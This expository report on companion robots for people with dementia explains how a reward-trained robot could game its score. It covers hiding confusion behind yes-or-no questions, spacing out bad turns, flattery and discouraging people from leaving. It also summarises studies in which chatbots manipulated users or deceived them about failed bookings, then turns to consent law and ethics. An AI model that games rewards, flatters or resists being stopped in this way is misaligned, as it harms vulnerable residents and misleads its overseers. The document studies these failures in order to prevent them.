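One of these faults can also lead to another. For example, a detector that misses confusion after short answers has a sensor error, which leads to gaming when training moves the robot towards questions that get short answers.

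### Yes-or-no questions that hide confusion

Under the reminiscence study's reward, a confusion flag costs 4.5 points, because the turn loses 2.5 points instead of earning 2. Suppose a woman is confused in 40% of turns, whatever the robot asks. An open question gives the detector a whole sentence to analyse, and it catches 70% of her confused turns. After a yes-or-no question it has only "yes" to go on, and it catches 20%. These rates are illustrative. The detector then flags 28% of turns with open questions and 8% with closed ones, and the average points for confusion are

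$$\text{open: } 2 - 4.5 \times 0.28 = 0.74 \qquad \text{closed: } 2 - 4.5 \times 0.08 = 1.64$$

The robot gains 0.9 points a turn by switching to closed questions, but the patient is confused just as often as before. False alarms wouldn't change this gain if they were equally common after open and closed questions.

The robot won't always switch to closed questions, because answers to them earn less. In the first reward table used by Yuan and colleagues, a relevant answer earns 3 points after an open question and 0.75 after a closed (yes-or-no) one, while silence loses 2 points after either. Suppose the woman gives a relevant answer to 90% of closed questions and is silent after the rest. If her mood is the same either way, the robot scores better with closed questions whenever she answers fewer than 67.5% of the open ones. If the detector worked equally well after both kinds of question,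 that threshold would be 49.5%. So if she answers between half and two-thirds of open questions, the robot favors closed ones only because the detector works better after one kind of question than the other.

It also affects the offer that follows two bad turns in a row. If the woman is confused on two consecutive turns and the detector's errors are independent, it flags both turns 49% of the time after open questions. After closed questions it flags both only 4% of the time, so she would rarely get the offer.

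The flag rate can fall without gaming, because yes-or-no questions are easier and the designers wanted the robot to use them with someone who is struggling. Gaming is likely if the flag rate differs a lot between the two kinds of question, but a carer who watches the same turns finds about as much confusion after both. The team can also ask a few questions both ways round. If she says yes to "Was this taken in the summer?" and later to "Was this taken in the winter?", her yes is poor evidence that she is following. The team should do this rarely, because reminiscence isn't supposed to feel like a test.

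One repair is to divide each flag rate by the detection rate for that kind of question. Here 0.28 / 0.7 and 0.08 / 0.2 both give 40%, so the advantage of closed questions disappears. But this requires measuring the detection rates. Estimating a rate of 20% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 turns in which she is truly confused, or roughly 150 closed questions, so someone who knows her would have to watch three full sessions. The corrected score is also noisier, because a single flag after a closed question now subtracts 22.5 points.

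Alternatively, the robot could ask a fixed open question every so often and score confusion only on the reply, so that its choice of other questions can't affect the measurement. However, it will sometimes ask an open question when the person is already confused.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more general approach that uses feedback to correct a faulty score. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected score does no worse than a reference policy. In a care home, the feedback would have to come from people who can tell whether the woman is confused.

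### One good turn between two bad ones

A single good turn resets the count that leads to the offer, so the robot could learn to follow every bad turn with a remark that almost anyone can answer ("Isn't that a lovely blue?") and then go back to the questions that were upsetting her. It only has to make the easy remark whenever the current turn is bad, which doesn't require remembering the previous turn.

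The reward in *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* makes this worthwhile. Suppose a woman is silent, upset and confused on every second turn, and calmly answers an easy question on the turns between. A 50-turn session scores

$$25 \times (-7.5) + 25 \times 3.75 + 15 = -78.75$$

If the two bad turns come together and she leaves after the robot makes its offer, the score is about −215. The robot scores far higher by keeping her for the whole session, even though she is miserable for half of it.

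The session printed in the reminiscence study contains a harmless version of this pattern. The simulated person is confused, recovers for one turn and is then confused again, so the robot makes no offer. The session has six bad turns and only one offer. One such sequence therefore isn't evidence of gaming, but a team can check for gaming by counting how often bad turns occur alone. If 15 of 50 turns were bad and fell at random, the chance of no two being adjacent would be about 1 in 400. Real distress tends to last, so without help from the robot, bad turns should cluster more than they would at random.

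Comforting someone after a bad turn is good care, but it also separates bad turns. Later turns should help distinguish it from gaming the reward. If the person is usually still all right five turns afterwards, the comfort probably worked.

A better rule would be to make the offer after any three bad turns in the last ten. This would cause slightly more interruptions. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of turns, independently, for someone who is following well, at least three flags would occur in 32% of ten-turn stretches, compared with 27% for two flags in a row. A robot could still learn to keep bad turns to two in ten, so it should also make the offer at fixed times, such as every ten minutes.

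### Topics that upset or flatter

A robot that chooses which photographs to show could learn that a woman always responds to a picture of her late husband. If the reward counts the words she says, the robot will score well even if she cries the whole time she talks about him. A penalty for low mood helps only if the robot can detect her distress.

Flattery also earns points, because the reminiscence study's reward gives 4.75 points for a relevant answer to an easy question when the person is cheerful and 3.75 when she is calm. Telling someone that she looked wonderful in her wedding dress is fine, but a robot rewarded for pleasing her might also agree when she says her daughter is stealing from her.

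The best-documented case of this involves a chatbot and, like the other chatbot research discussed here, did not concern dementia. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

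The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Willison (2025) quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. A care home could apply this lesson by holding back a robot's new policy when a carer is uneasy about it, even if the policy scores better than the old one.

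A team can look for provocation by breaking down the robot's points by topic. If two or three topics earn most of the points, staff should check how the person is an hour after talking about them. A tester can check for flattery by playing a resident and making statements that a good carer wouldn't simply endorse, such as "I've decided to stop taking my tablets" or, on a day when her son came, "Nobody ever visits me." The team then counts how often the robot agrees.

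Families can sort photographs into those the robot may show, those it should ask about first and those it should avoid. The team can also give a calm mood the same points as a cheerful one. Both changes have drawbacks. A widow may want to talk about her husband even if it makes her cry, and banning the subject would prevent that. If calm and cheerful moods earned equal points, the robot could no longer use its score to learn what makes her laugh.

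### Making it awkward to leave

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, show what can happen when a company earns more if people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play users who said goodbye after only four exchanges, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did this in none of its 200 replies, so the tactic is a design choice.

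In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted to a bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the bot wished them a peaceful day, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds.

Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. De Freitas and his colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of those people said again that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One reassured the bot that it had been "more than enough". All of these replies would have raised the score of a robot rewarded for the number of turns.

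A companion robot that loses 200 points when someone leaves has much the same incentive as the apps. It is also in the room with the person, who may not know how to switch it off.

The simplest sign in the logs is how many times the robot speaks after a person first tries to leave. Searching for the word "goodbye" will miss most attempts. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 common farewell phrases, and only 12% to 23% of the conversations in each set contained one. Test scripts for a robot should therefore include someone who says she is tired, asks what time supper is, or turns her chair away.

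The fix is to take the goodbye out of the robot's control. Once the robot detects that someone wants to leave, it says one fixed closing sentence and stops, and nothing that happens afterwards earns or loses points. It will sometimes end a conversation by mistake, for example when a woman is telling a story in which her sister says goodbye, and she or a member of staff will then have to restart it. The robot also loses some information, since people sometimes leave because they are upset, but the penalties for the turns before they left still reflect that distress.

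### Favouring residents who talk easily

Some care homes would share one robot among many residents. Under the reminiscence study's reward, the robot gains 3.75 points a turn with a woman who calmly answers easy questions and loses 3.5 points a turn with a man who is usually silent, neutral and confused. Over 50 turns, it scores 362.5 points more with her. If the robot chooses whom to approach in the lounge, it will learn to go to her. The same thing can happen if a manager sends the robot wherever the chart shows the most engagement.

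A shared policy can also treat a few people badly without much effect on the average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the clearest demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and approved when the model gave it.

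When only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from the description of the user's character included with each conversation. It encouraged them and gave everybody else sensible advice, even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. The users were simulated, and they differed more sharply than the residents of one care home would. But the experiment shows why a good average score is poor evidence that a robot treats everyone well.

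A team can check for this by listing the minutes each resident spent with the robot every week and looking first at the residents with the fewest. It should also compare the carers' ratings resident by resident. Somebody should ask the residents who get little time whether they want more, since a quiet man who gets five minutes a week may prefer it that way.

Staff can stop the robot from choosing whom it talks to by setting each person's time in advance. The score should then be used only to compare different ways of talking to the same person. But if the robot splits its time equally between the talkative woman and the silent man, its average score falls from 3.75 to about 0.1 points a turn, and whoever pays for the robot may wrongly conclude that it has stopped working.

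### Testing before the robot meets residents

Simulators can reveal some of this gaming in advance, but only if they include the robot's errors in perceiving the person. The reminiscence simulation and the causal-learning study that reuses it both score the robot on the simulated person's true state. A policy trained this way can't learn to exploit a detector's errors, so that fault would first appear if the robot kept learning with a real resident.

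1. Choose a base policy, such as asking easy questions, explaining when the person is confused and comforting her when she is upset. Write down which results would stop the robot from going any further.
2. Add a detector to the simulator, with error rates that depend on what the robot has just asked. Train the robot on the detected state, but keep a second total based on the true state. If the first total rises above the base policy's and the second doesn't, the robot is gaming the detector.
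3. Try to make it happen. Train extra copies with a worse detector, a bigger stop penalty or points for talk alone, and look at what they learn. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also proposes putting the scoring system itself under stress.
4. Have carers or actors play difficult moments with the robot, such as leaving early, crying over a photograph or saying yes to everything. Each scene needs a matched version without the difficulty, so that the team can tell what the difficulty changed.
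5. Ask people with experience of dementia care to rate recordings from both policies. They should not know which policy they are watching or what it scored. To detect a fall in confusion from 40% of turns to 30%, they would need to rate about 350 turns from each policy, and more if the turns come from only a few people.

Language models could do the rating much faster, but a recent benchmark, *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), shows the risk. It tested whether chatbots encourage people who are becoming too attached to them. A language model played four invented users who grew more attached or dependent over up to 12 turns, as well as control versions who didn't. Two language models rated every reply in 800 conversations with eight chatbots, and one of these raters had also played the users.

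According to the main judge, six of the eight chatbots encouraged the most attached users significantly more than the controls. The two judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, and in seven of those they disagreed about the direction of the effect, even though their overall scores correlated at 0.80, which is normally considered good agreement.

The high correlation came largely from differences between chatbots. Among conversations with the same chatbot, the judges' scores correlated at only 0.47 on average. A team comparing two policies on one robot depends on this within-chatbot agreement, so it should check a language model's ratings against people's ratings of the same robot before relying on them.

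A robot that passes these tests may still be unsafe with residents, because they will behave in ways the test scripts don't include. Staff therefore have to watch for the same signs once the robot is in use.

### Why a good first week proves little

People often like a new companion for a while, so a short trial can make engagement look better for them than it is. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 adults in Britain chat to a language model every weekday for four weeks. They made the model friendlier and more personal for some participants, and more distant for others.

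In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People also became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the friendlier versions. They rated these versions no more helpful than the distant ones, and four weeks of chatting did not discernibly improve their psychological and social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings of the kind used to train models overestimate how much people will like this friendliness later.

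Over longer periods, heavy use is associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. People who used the app more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Through this link, each standard deviation of use was associated with a drop in wellbeing of only about 0.02 standard deviations. The link between use and time with others may also run the other way, since people who see less of others may turn to a chatbot.

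A controlled experiment at the University of British Columbia avoids that problem. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), a blog account of the study, reports that nearly 300 new students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive bot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the bot did no better than the journal.

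Other evidence is more favourable to companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely straight after talking to it than just before. A Durham University Business School press release, *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, describes research with 1,447 people. Those who found their AI companion attentive and non-judgmental tended to be less lonely. However, the researchers recommend such companions as temporary support.

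Companion chatbots also don't seem to be especially habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared one with word games in a three-week trial. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

These findings can be consistent if a conversation brings relief for an hour but the relief doesn't add up over weeks. They may not apply to care homes, because a resident without visitors may have nobody else to talk to that afternoon, whereas a student who chats to a bot could have gone out instead. But they are a reason to compare the robot with something else staff could offer, such as a phone call from a volunteer, and to continue the trial after the novelty has worn off.

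### How much harm can six gentle actions do?

A designer could object that chatbots are a poor comparison because the reminiscence robot can only ask, repeat, explain and comfort. It can't plead with someone to stay or tell her that it exists only for her. This is a good argument about the worst cases. The robot's policy also covers only 18 states, so a carer can read it on a card in a few minutes and cross out anything she dislikes.

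But the robot can still game the reward in two ways using only the actions on that list. It can hide confusion by asking easy questions, and it can avoid making the offer by asking an easy question after a bad turn. Each action looks kind on its own, so a carer reading the card would probably approve it. A short list of actions limits how much harm the robot can do in one turn, but the team still has to check the pattern over a whole session.

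The argument is much weaker when a language model chooses the words. In the last version of the causal-learning study, the policy selects "easy question" and GPT-5 writes up to two sentences. GPT-5 could write "Shall we look at just one more? I'd be sad to stop now", and this would count as an easy question. A log that stored only the action number would show nothing unusual, so the logs have to include the words.

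GPT-5 was not trained on the robot's reward in that study, so it could not have learned to game it. It may still have tendencies from its earlier training. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they try to form a relationship with the user, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. A care home that moved its robot to a newer model might therefore get a robot that tries harder to form a relationship with residents, even though the policy had not changed. The team should keep to one version of the model and repeat the tests before replacing it.

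GPT-5 also infers the person's state in this version. If a team used those judgements as the reward, the same model would ask the questions and score the answers, and it might score a confused "yes" as a good reply. A separate judge would be safer but slower, and it could still be wrong.

The risk grows if a team trains the language model itself on engagement. Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards for this kind of training. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a flight-booking task, this stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed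 to detect the harm.

A filter on a companion robot could fail in the same way. It might block "Please don't go" but allow "It's raining out there, isn't it?", which could persuade a person to stay just as well.

The safest fix is to have carers write every sentence, with blanks for names and places, but then the robot can't respond properly when she mentions that Frank taught her to swim off the boat. A reasonable compromise is to let the language model talk freely about the photograph, but use fixed sentences when she is upset or wants to leave, or when it is time to offer to stop. She may notice that the robot suddenly sounds stiff, so a team should test whether that bothers people.

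## Consent, refusal and honesty

A woman who agreed on Monday to try a companion robot may have forgotten by Thursday, and she may not want it then. The law, which differs between countries, governs whether a care home may bring her the robot at all. A person still has to ask her and watch her to find out whether she wants it there that afternoon.

### Whether she can decide for herself

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions by and for people who may lack mental capacity, the ability to make a particular decision when it has to be made. Staff must start by assuming that a person has capacity. They can conclude otherwise only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up, or communicate a choice by any means.

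A diagnosis of dementia doesn't settle whether a person can decide for herself about using a robot. Before concluding that she can't, staff must take all practicable steps to help her decide, such as using pictures or simpler words. She can have capacity even if she retains the information only briefly, so forgetting the conversation by supper doesn't mean she lacked it. She also has the right to make a decision that others think unwise, such as turning down a robot her family has paid for.

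Capacity also depends on the decision. She may understand that a machine will ask about her photographs, but not that it scores her answers and changes its questions in response. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences, so to agree to a recording she would need a rough idea of who might listen to it. A single assessment of her "capacity to use the robot" would miss these differences.

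### Who decides if she can't

In England and Wales, a daughter cannot consent on her mother's behalf just because she is next of kin, though many families assume she can. She can decide only if her mother gave her a lasting power of attorney for personal welfare while she still had capacity, or if a court has appointed her as a deputy with that power. Otherwise, the staff decide in the mother's best interests. They must consult her family and carers where practicable, involve her as far as she is able, and consider her past and present wishes, beliefs and values. They must also consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well, so a home that can run the robot without keeping recordings would find it hard to justify keeping them.

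Section 33 of the same Act sets stricter rules for research involving people who lack capacity. Researchers may not do anything to which a person "appears to object", unless it protects her from harm or relieves pain. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the project, they must withdraw her without delay. They must also put her interests above those of science and society.

A robot that keeps learning may fall under the research rules even if the home considers its use to be care. The Act protects carers from liability only if they reasonably believe that what they do is in the person's best interests. That is hard to claim when the robot picks a question at random even though another action has a higher value in its table. A team that wants the robot to experiment on residents should probably seek research approval.

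The difference between ordinary care and research also matters for old wishes. Suppose a man once wrote to his son that he never wanted to be left with a talking machine, but he now laughs with the robot every afternoon. In ordinary care, staff would weigh the letter against his obvious enjoyment. In research, he would be excluded if the researchers knew about the letter and he hadn't withdrawn it. If he had instead written that he agreed to take part, that wouldn't entitle the researchers to continue if he objected today.

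Other legal systems divide these powers differently. In Scotland, the nearest relative can consent to research if no guardian or attorney has the power to do so. US federal research rules accept consent from a legally authorised representative, and state law determines who that is. Some studies avoid the problem by excluding people who can't consent. *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* (Lima, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) did this, and everyone in the Co-STAR home study could also consent. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about people in the later stages, for whom permission is hardest to judge.

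A June 2026 UK Supreme Court ruling could confuse British care homes on this point. The court decided that someone who lacks capacity to choose where she lives can still validly consent to confinement there. According to *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026), she needs only a basic understanding of her living circumstances and must show that she accepts them. Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

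The ruling concerns the right to liberty. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) explains that this kind of consent does not count as consent to care and treatment. A care home can't treat a woman's contentment in the lounge as agreement to have her voice recorded.

### Five permissions

A single yes to "the robot" would cover at least five different things, and she may want only some of them.

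| What she agrees to | What someone could tell her | What happens if she says no |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | "This is a machine that asks about your photographs." | Staff take the robot away |
| Recording | "It keeps your voice, and people can listen to it later." | The software deletes the sound once it has transcribed it, and the transcript after the session |
| Inference of mood | "It guesses whether you're upset, and it's sometimes wrong." | It makes no estimate of mood or confusion and asks only easy questions |
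| Learning | "It notices what gets you talking and does more of that." | The policy stays fixed, with no random actions |
| Sharing | "Your daughter could read what you said today." | Staff and family hear only about emergencies |

If she refuses to let the robot estimate her mood, it can't detect that she is upset, so a member of staff should sit nearby. The question about sharing may need a separate answer for each recipient, since she might tell a nurse things about her marriage that she wouldn't tell her daughter.

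Monitoring a person's health needs separate consent from conversation. Some of the dementia professionals Lima and colleagues interviewed hoped that a robot could detect decline from a person's language or tone of voice and alert the carer. That could be useful, but a woman who agreed to chat about a harbour has not agreed to a daily memory test. Carers in the same study worried about who would see such data. One said that she wouldn't share the name of her mother's medicine without knowing how the system handled that information.

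Honouring these choices is technically possible. The robot that Akinrintoyo and Salomons put in people's homes recorded no video and stored its sound recordings in the home. Undoing what a robot has learned is harder, because deleting a recording doesn't reverse the changes that a resident's answers made to the robot's table of values. If she has her own copy of the table, staff can quickly restore its original values. If all the residents share one table, her answers will already have affected how the robot talks to everyone else. The team should explain this to her before she agrees.

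### The man in the next chair

The robot's microphone in a lounge also picks up people who haven't agreed to be recorded. A man in the next chair may be telling his wife about his bladder, and he may lack the capacity to consent to being recorded. He can also overhear the robot asking his neighbour about her late brother, and her answer.

Software that separates voices doesn't solve this, because it has to capture everyone's speech before it can discard any of it. Teaching it to recognise and ignore the man's voice would mean collecting a sample from him. It is simpler not to keep any sound from shared rooms. A clip-on microphone picks up less of other people's talk, and a light on the robot can show visitors and staff when it is listening.

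A side room protects both residents better, but she would be alone with a machine, away from the company in the lounge, and staff might not notice that she had had enough. For personal subjects such as a death or a marriage, the side room is probably still the better choice if somebody looks in. Neighbours should also be able to object to the robot simply because it is noisy.

### Asking again at every session

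*Process Consent and Research with Older Persons Living with Dementia* (Dewing, 2008) describes a way for research to include people who can't give informed consent but can still show what they want. The method is called process consent because the researcher seeks agreement repeatedly instead of relying on one signature. Agreement shown in speech or behaviour by someone who may lack legal capacity is usually called assent, and refusal is called dissent.

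The method has five parts, which adapt easily to a robot. Before the first session, someone learns how the woman looks and behaves when she is well. They also get permission from staff or relatives to approach her, though Dewing stresses that this is not consent on her behalf. Next they establish whether she has legal capacity and, if not, what choices she can still make. They then introduce the robot in whatever way suits her. For a study of wandering, Dewing let people handle the video camera she planned to use. A carer could likewise put the robot on the table, switched off, and let the woman pick it up.

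The fourth part is to check her agreement again on every occasion, and during each one. If possible, someone who knows her confirms the judgement. Afterwards, the carer helps her settle into whatever she does next and passes on any concerns about her wellbeing, preferably with her agreement.

Dewing also gives researchers three questions to keep asking: how they know that the person is consenting, what she understands of her consent, and how she would show reluctance. Researchers should write down the answer to the third question before the robot arrives. A note such as "She goes quiet and smooths her skirt" helps a care assistant who has never met her recognise reluctance. Without it, staff may decide what the skirt-smoothing meant only after seeing whether she stayed.

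Research ethics committees in the UK and Ireland have approved studies that used process consent. *A processural consent methodology with people diagnosed with dementia* reports that eight people with a range of diagnoses made and voiced their own decisions about research. This shows that process consent can work, but not how often researchers misread participants. Dewing acknowledges that the method relies heavily on the researcher's skill, and that some people can no longer make or communicate even small choices.

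Asking carefully for consent also takes time, and five minutes before a half-hour session is a lot for a care home that bought the robot because it was short of staff. The robot can't do the asking, because the resident is deciding whether to use the robot itself and its estimates of her mood are unreliable. If nobody has five minutes to ask her, she should probably do without the robot that day.

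### How an engagement score treats refusal

Some people say no outright. Others turn the chair, shut their eyes, push the tablet away, stand up, pluck at their sleeves or answer "yes, yes" to everything. None of these signs is conclusive, and silence is the hardest to interpret. A person who raises her voice may only be annoyed that the robot misheard her, as some participants in India were, but her raised voice is still a good reason to pause and ask.

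Measures of engagement usually count behaviour that may signal refusal as poor performance. When Lima and colleagues coded their videos, they counted looking away from both the robot and the researcher as "not engaged", and limited participation as negative verbal engagement. This is a reasonable way to describe a session. But if a program is rewarded for engagement measured this way, it scores low when a woman looks away, and it becomes more likely to repeat any remark that gets her to look at the robot again.

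A robot that adapts to help someone can also miss a sign that she wants to stop. Akinrintoyo and Salomons suggest that a robot that detects slower replies could simplify its questions or give more context, to help keep the person engaged over the long term. This would help someone who is looking for a word, but someone who is slow because she wants to be left alone would keep getting easier questions. Simplifying once is reasonable, but if it doesn't help, the robot should ask whether she wants to carry on.

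Training can also remove the evidence of whether people want the robot. According to Kelly and colleagues, the Supreme Court noted that sedatives are relevant when judging whether someone is being confined, because they can suppress objections. A policy trained to prevent refusals raises a similar problem. If a resident's refusals fall from five a week to one, she may have come to like the robot, or the robot may have become better at distracting her when she tries to stop.

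### A stop that always works

The safest design lets a person stop the conversation whatever the learned policy or the language model would have done next. This should work even when the robot's speech recognition is poor, and it can't depend on a special phrase. In the Indian study, participants often forgot the name they had to say before each question to one of the robots, and about half of those who answered the questionnaire felt unable to use the smart speaker or the on-screen robot on their own.

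Software that misses a softly spoken "stop" once will probably miss it again, so a person with Alzheimer's also needs a way to stop the robot without speaking, such as a large button or a cover that switches it off when closed. Staff can watch for the signs listed in the person's notes that they want to stop, and press the button for them. The robot will sometimes stop by mistake, but restarting it takes only a few seconds.

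The robot should offer to stop at the start of a conversation and at fixed times after that, without waiting for the person to become upset. A clock should control these offers so that training can't make them rarer. The answer may be unclear, since "Shall we carry on or stop?" often gets "yes" from someone who caught only half of the question. In that case, the robot could stop talking and leave any photograph they were discussing on the screen, as the person may be happy just to look at it.

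Finally, the robot should neither gain nor lose points when a person stops the conversation. Removing the stop penalty isn't enough, because stopping also ends whatever the robot expected to gain or lose afterwards. Under the first reward table from the reminiscence study, a woman who calmly answers easy questions earns the robot 3.75 points a turn, so continuing is worth 75 points with discounting. For a man who is usually silent, neutral and confused, continuing is worth −70. Even without a stop penalty, the robot would still learn to keep the woman talking and to get the man to stop.

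To prevent this, the program can leave out the turn in which someone refuses, so that the refusal doesn't change its estimates. The team should also compare sessions by their average score per turn. A session of ten pleasant turns and one of fifty would then both score 3.75, whereas their totals would be 37.5 and 187.5.

The disadvantage of this neutrality is that the program doesn't learn which questions lead people to stop. If a question about a woman's wedding delighted her half the time and made her ask to stop the other half, the program would learn only from the happy answers and rate the question highly. Staff therefore have to find such questions themselves. If the log keeps the robot's last remark before every stop, they can see that three stops in a fortnight followed the wedding question and take it off the list. A penalty for stops would steer the program away from the question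 automatically, but it would also reward the robot for making it harder to leave.

### No every morning, yes every afternoon

A woman may send the robot away every morning and enjoy it every afternoon. The Mental Capacity Act requires anyone judging her best interests to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. If she thinks most clearly at three o'clock, staff should ask her then about recording and sharing. Her agreement doesn't permit them to override her refusal at nine the next morning.

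In a research project, her morning refusals are harder to deal with, because section 33 distinguishes between objecting to something and wanting to leave the project, and "Take that thing away" could mean either. She would lose afternoons that she enjoys if the team always treated it as a withdrawal, but would have no way to leave the project if they never did. When she is plainly talking about the robot in front of her, it seems fair to remove it and ask her about the project that afternoon, with someone who knows her well. If she says that she doesn't want to do this any more, the team should withdraw her at once.

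Being asked every morning is also a nuisance. If she were willing half the time, the chance of seven refusals in a row would be 1 in 128. After a week of refusals, staff should stop bringing the robot in the mornings, and perhaps try once more a month later. They should also look for a cause. She may be in pain before her tablets take effect, or she may not have her hearing aids in.

A robot rewarded for its total score over the day would do the opposite. Her afternoons already score well, so it could gain points most easily in the morning. If opening with her husband's photograph kept her there for 20 calm turns, it would add 75 points, and the robot would learn to do it again. When refusals are left out and sessions are judged by their average, the robot gains nothing by persuading her to stay.

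The robot should accept a resident's first refusal. Some carers will object that this is too strict, because they coax people through washing and breakfast every day and know residents who refuse every activity and then enjoy it. But talking to a robot isn't a necessity like eating. Apathy is a better objection, because a resident who turns down everything could end up with no stimulation at all. In that case a carer who knows her, rather than the robot, could reasonably invite her a second time, since the carer can see her face and will remember how she was yesterday.

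### The deception argument

A robot can respect every refusal and still mislead the person it talks to. Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) makes the best-known version of this criticism.

1. A robot has no feelings, so it can't care about a person or understand what she tells it.
2. Much of the comfort of having a companion comes from believing that the companion cares.
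3. A robot can therefore give this comfort only to someone who is mistaken about it.
4. Such a mistake is bad for her even if it feels pleasant, because people want to be cared for and not merely to feel that they are.
5. People who provide a robot for this comfort are relying on her mistake, and so they wrong her.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey were less absolute in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). Their six ethical concerns about robots in elder care included deception and infantilisation, reduced human contact, and losses of control, privacy and liberty. They also thought robots could benefit older people, and that these benefits had to be balanced against the harms.

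The second premise is weaker for some robots than for others. People enjoy films without believing them, and a woman who talks about her childhood harbour may be enjoying the memory more than the listener. One participant with dementia in India liked a robot with a face because it spared him "the feeling of talking to a device", which suggests he knew what it was. The premise holds better for the 96-year-old in Osaka who took the remotely operated robot for a child. One of the professionals in India similarly worried that people with psychosis "may end up thinking it's a real person".

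Andreas Matthias challenged the fourth premise in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015). He argued that deception by a robot can be permissible, depending on how it affects the patient's trust and autonomy. His argument is plausible for a patient who could see through the pretence and chooses to go along with it. It is harder to apply to a patient who can no longer discover the truth, because she can't agree to the pretence or end it.

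John Danaher's reply, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), is more useful to a designer. He distinguishes a robot that seems to have feelings it lacks from one that hides abilities it has. In his view, the first isn't really deception if the robot behaves consistently as though it had the feelings, but hiding abilities is a serious wrong, close to betrayal. A companion robot can do both at once. It may seem interested when it tells a man "I'd love to hear about your boat", while also scoring his confusion for a report to his daughter. Even someone who accepts Danaher's view of the apparent interest should insist on telling the man about the scoring.

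Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, also point out that nurses sometimes fake warmth and their patients still feel well cared for. But a nurse who does this still understands what fear is and can notice that a patient has stopped eating, so the patient is mostly right about what the nurse can do for her, even though she misjudges the nurse's mood.

The Sparrows' argument gives designers a good reason not to make the comfort a robot offers depend on a mistake about what it is, though it doesn't show that nobody with dementia should talk to one. The robot can introduce itself as a machine at the start of each session, never claim to have feelings or a childhood, and answer truthfully whenever the person asks what it is. If this upsets the person every time, the robot isn't right for them.

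The right response is less clear when she is happily mistaken about what the robot is and hasn't asked. Correcting her repeatedly could humiliate her, and the robot has already told her plainly once that day, when it introduced itself. A carer should step in if she starts to act on the mistake, for example by saving her lunch for the robot or staying up to look after it.

### What people say when asked

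Lima and colleagues interviewed 11 people with mild to moderate dementia in Chennai, 11 carers and relatives, and 7 professionals. The people with dementia tried three talking machines for four or five minutes each. They talked about reminders, being understood and being able to follow the robot's speech. Carers hoped that such a machine would ease loneliness. Some participants thought the machine with a body looked like a toy, and worried about feeling infantilised.

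These were first impressions from a small group of English speakers with an average of 13 years of education. Interviews also can't settle the argument about deception, because a person who doesn't know they have been deceived has no reason to complain.

Mihailov and Wangmo drew on interviews about the robot Pepper with 67 people in Switzerland: 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers. Many objections were that it was cold and couldn't form a relationship, rather than that it might fool anyone. Others saw advantages in a machine that doesn't judge. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than a succession of different carers, and a family carer thought care from a robot would be better than none.

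### Extra company or a replacement

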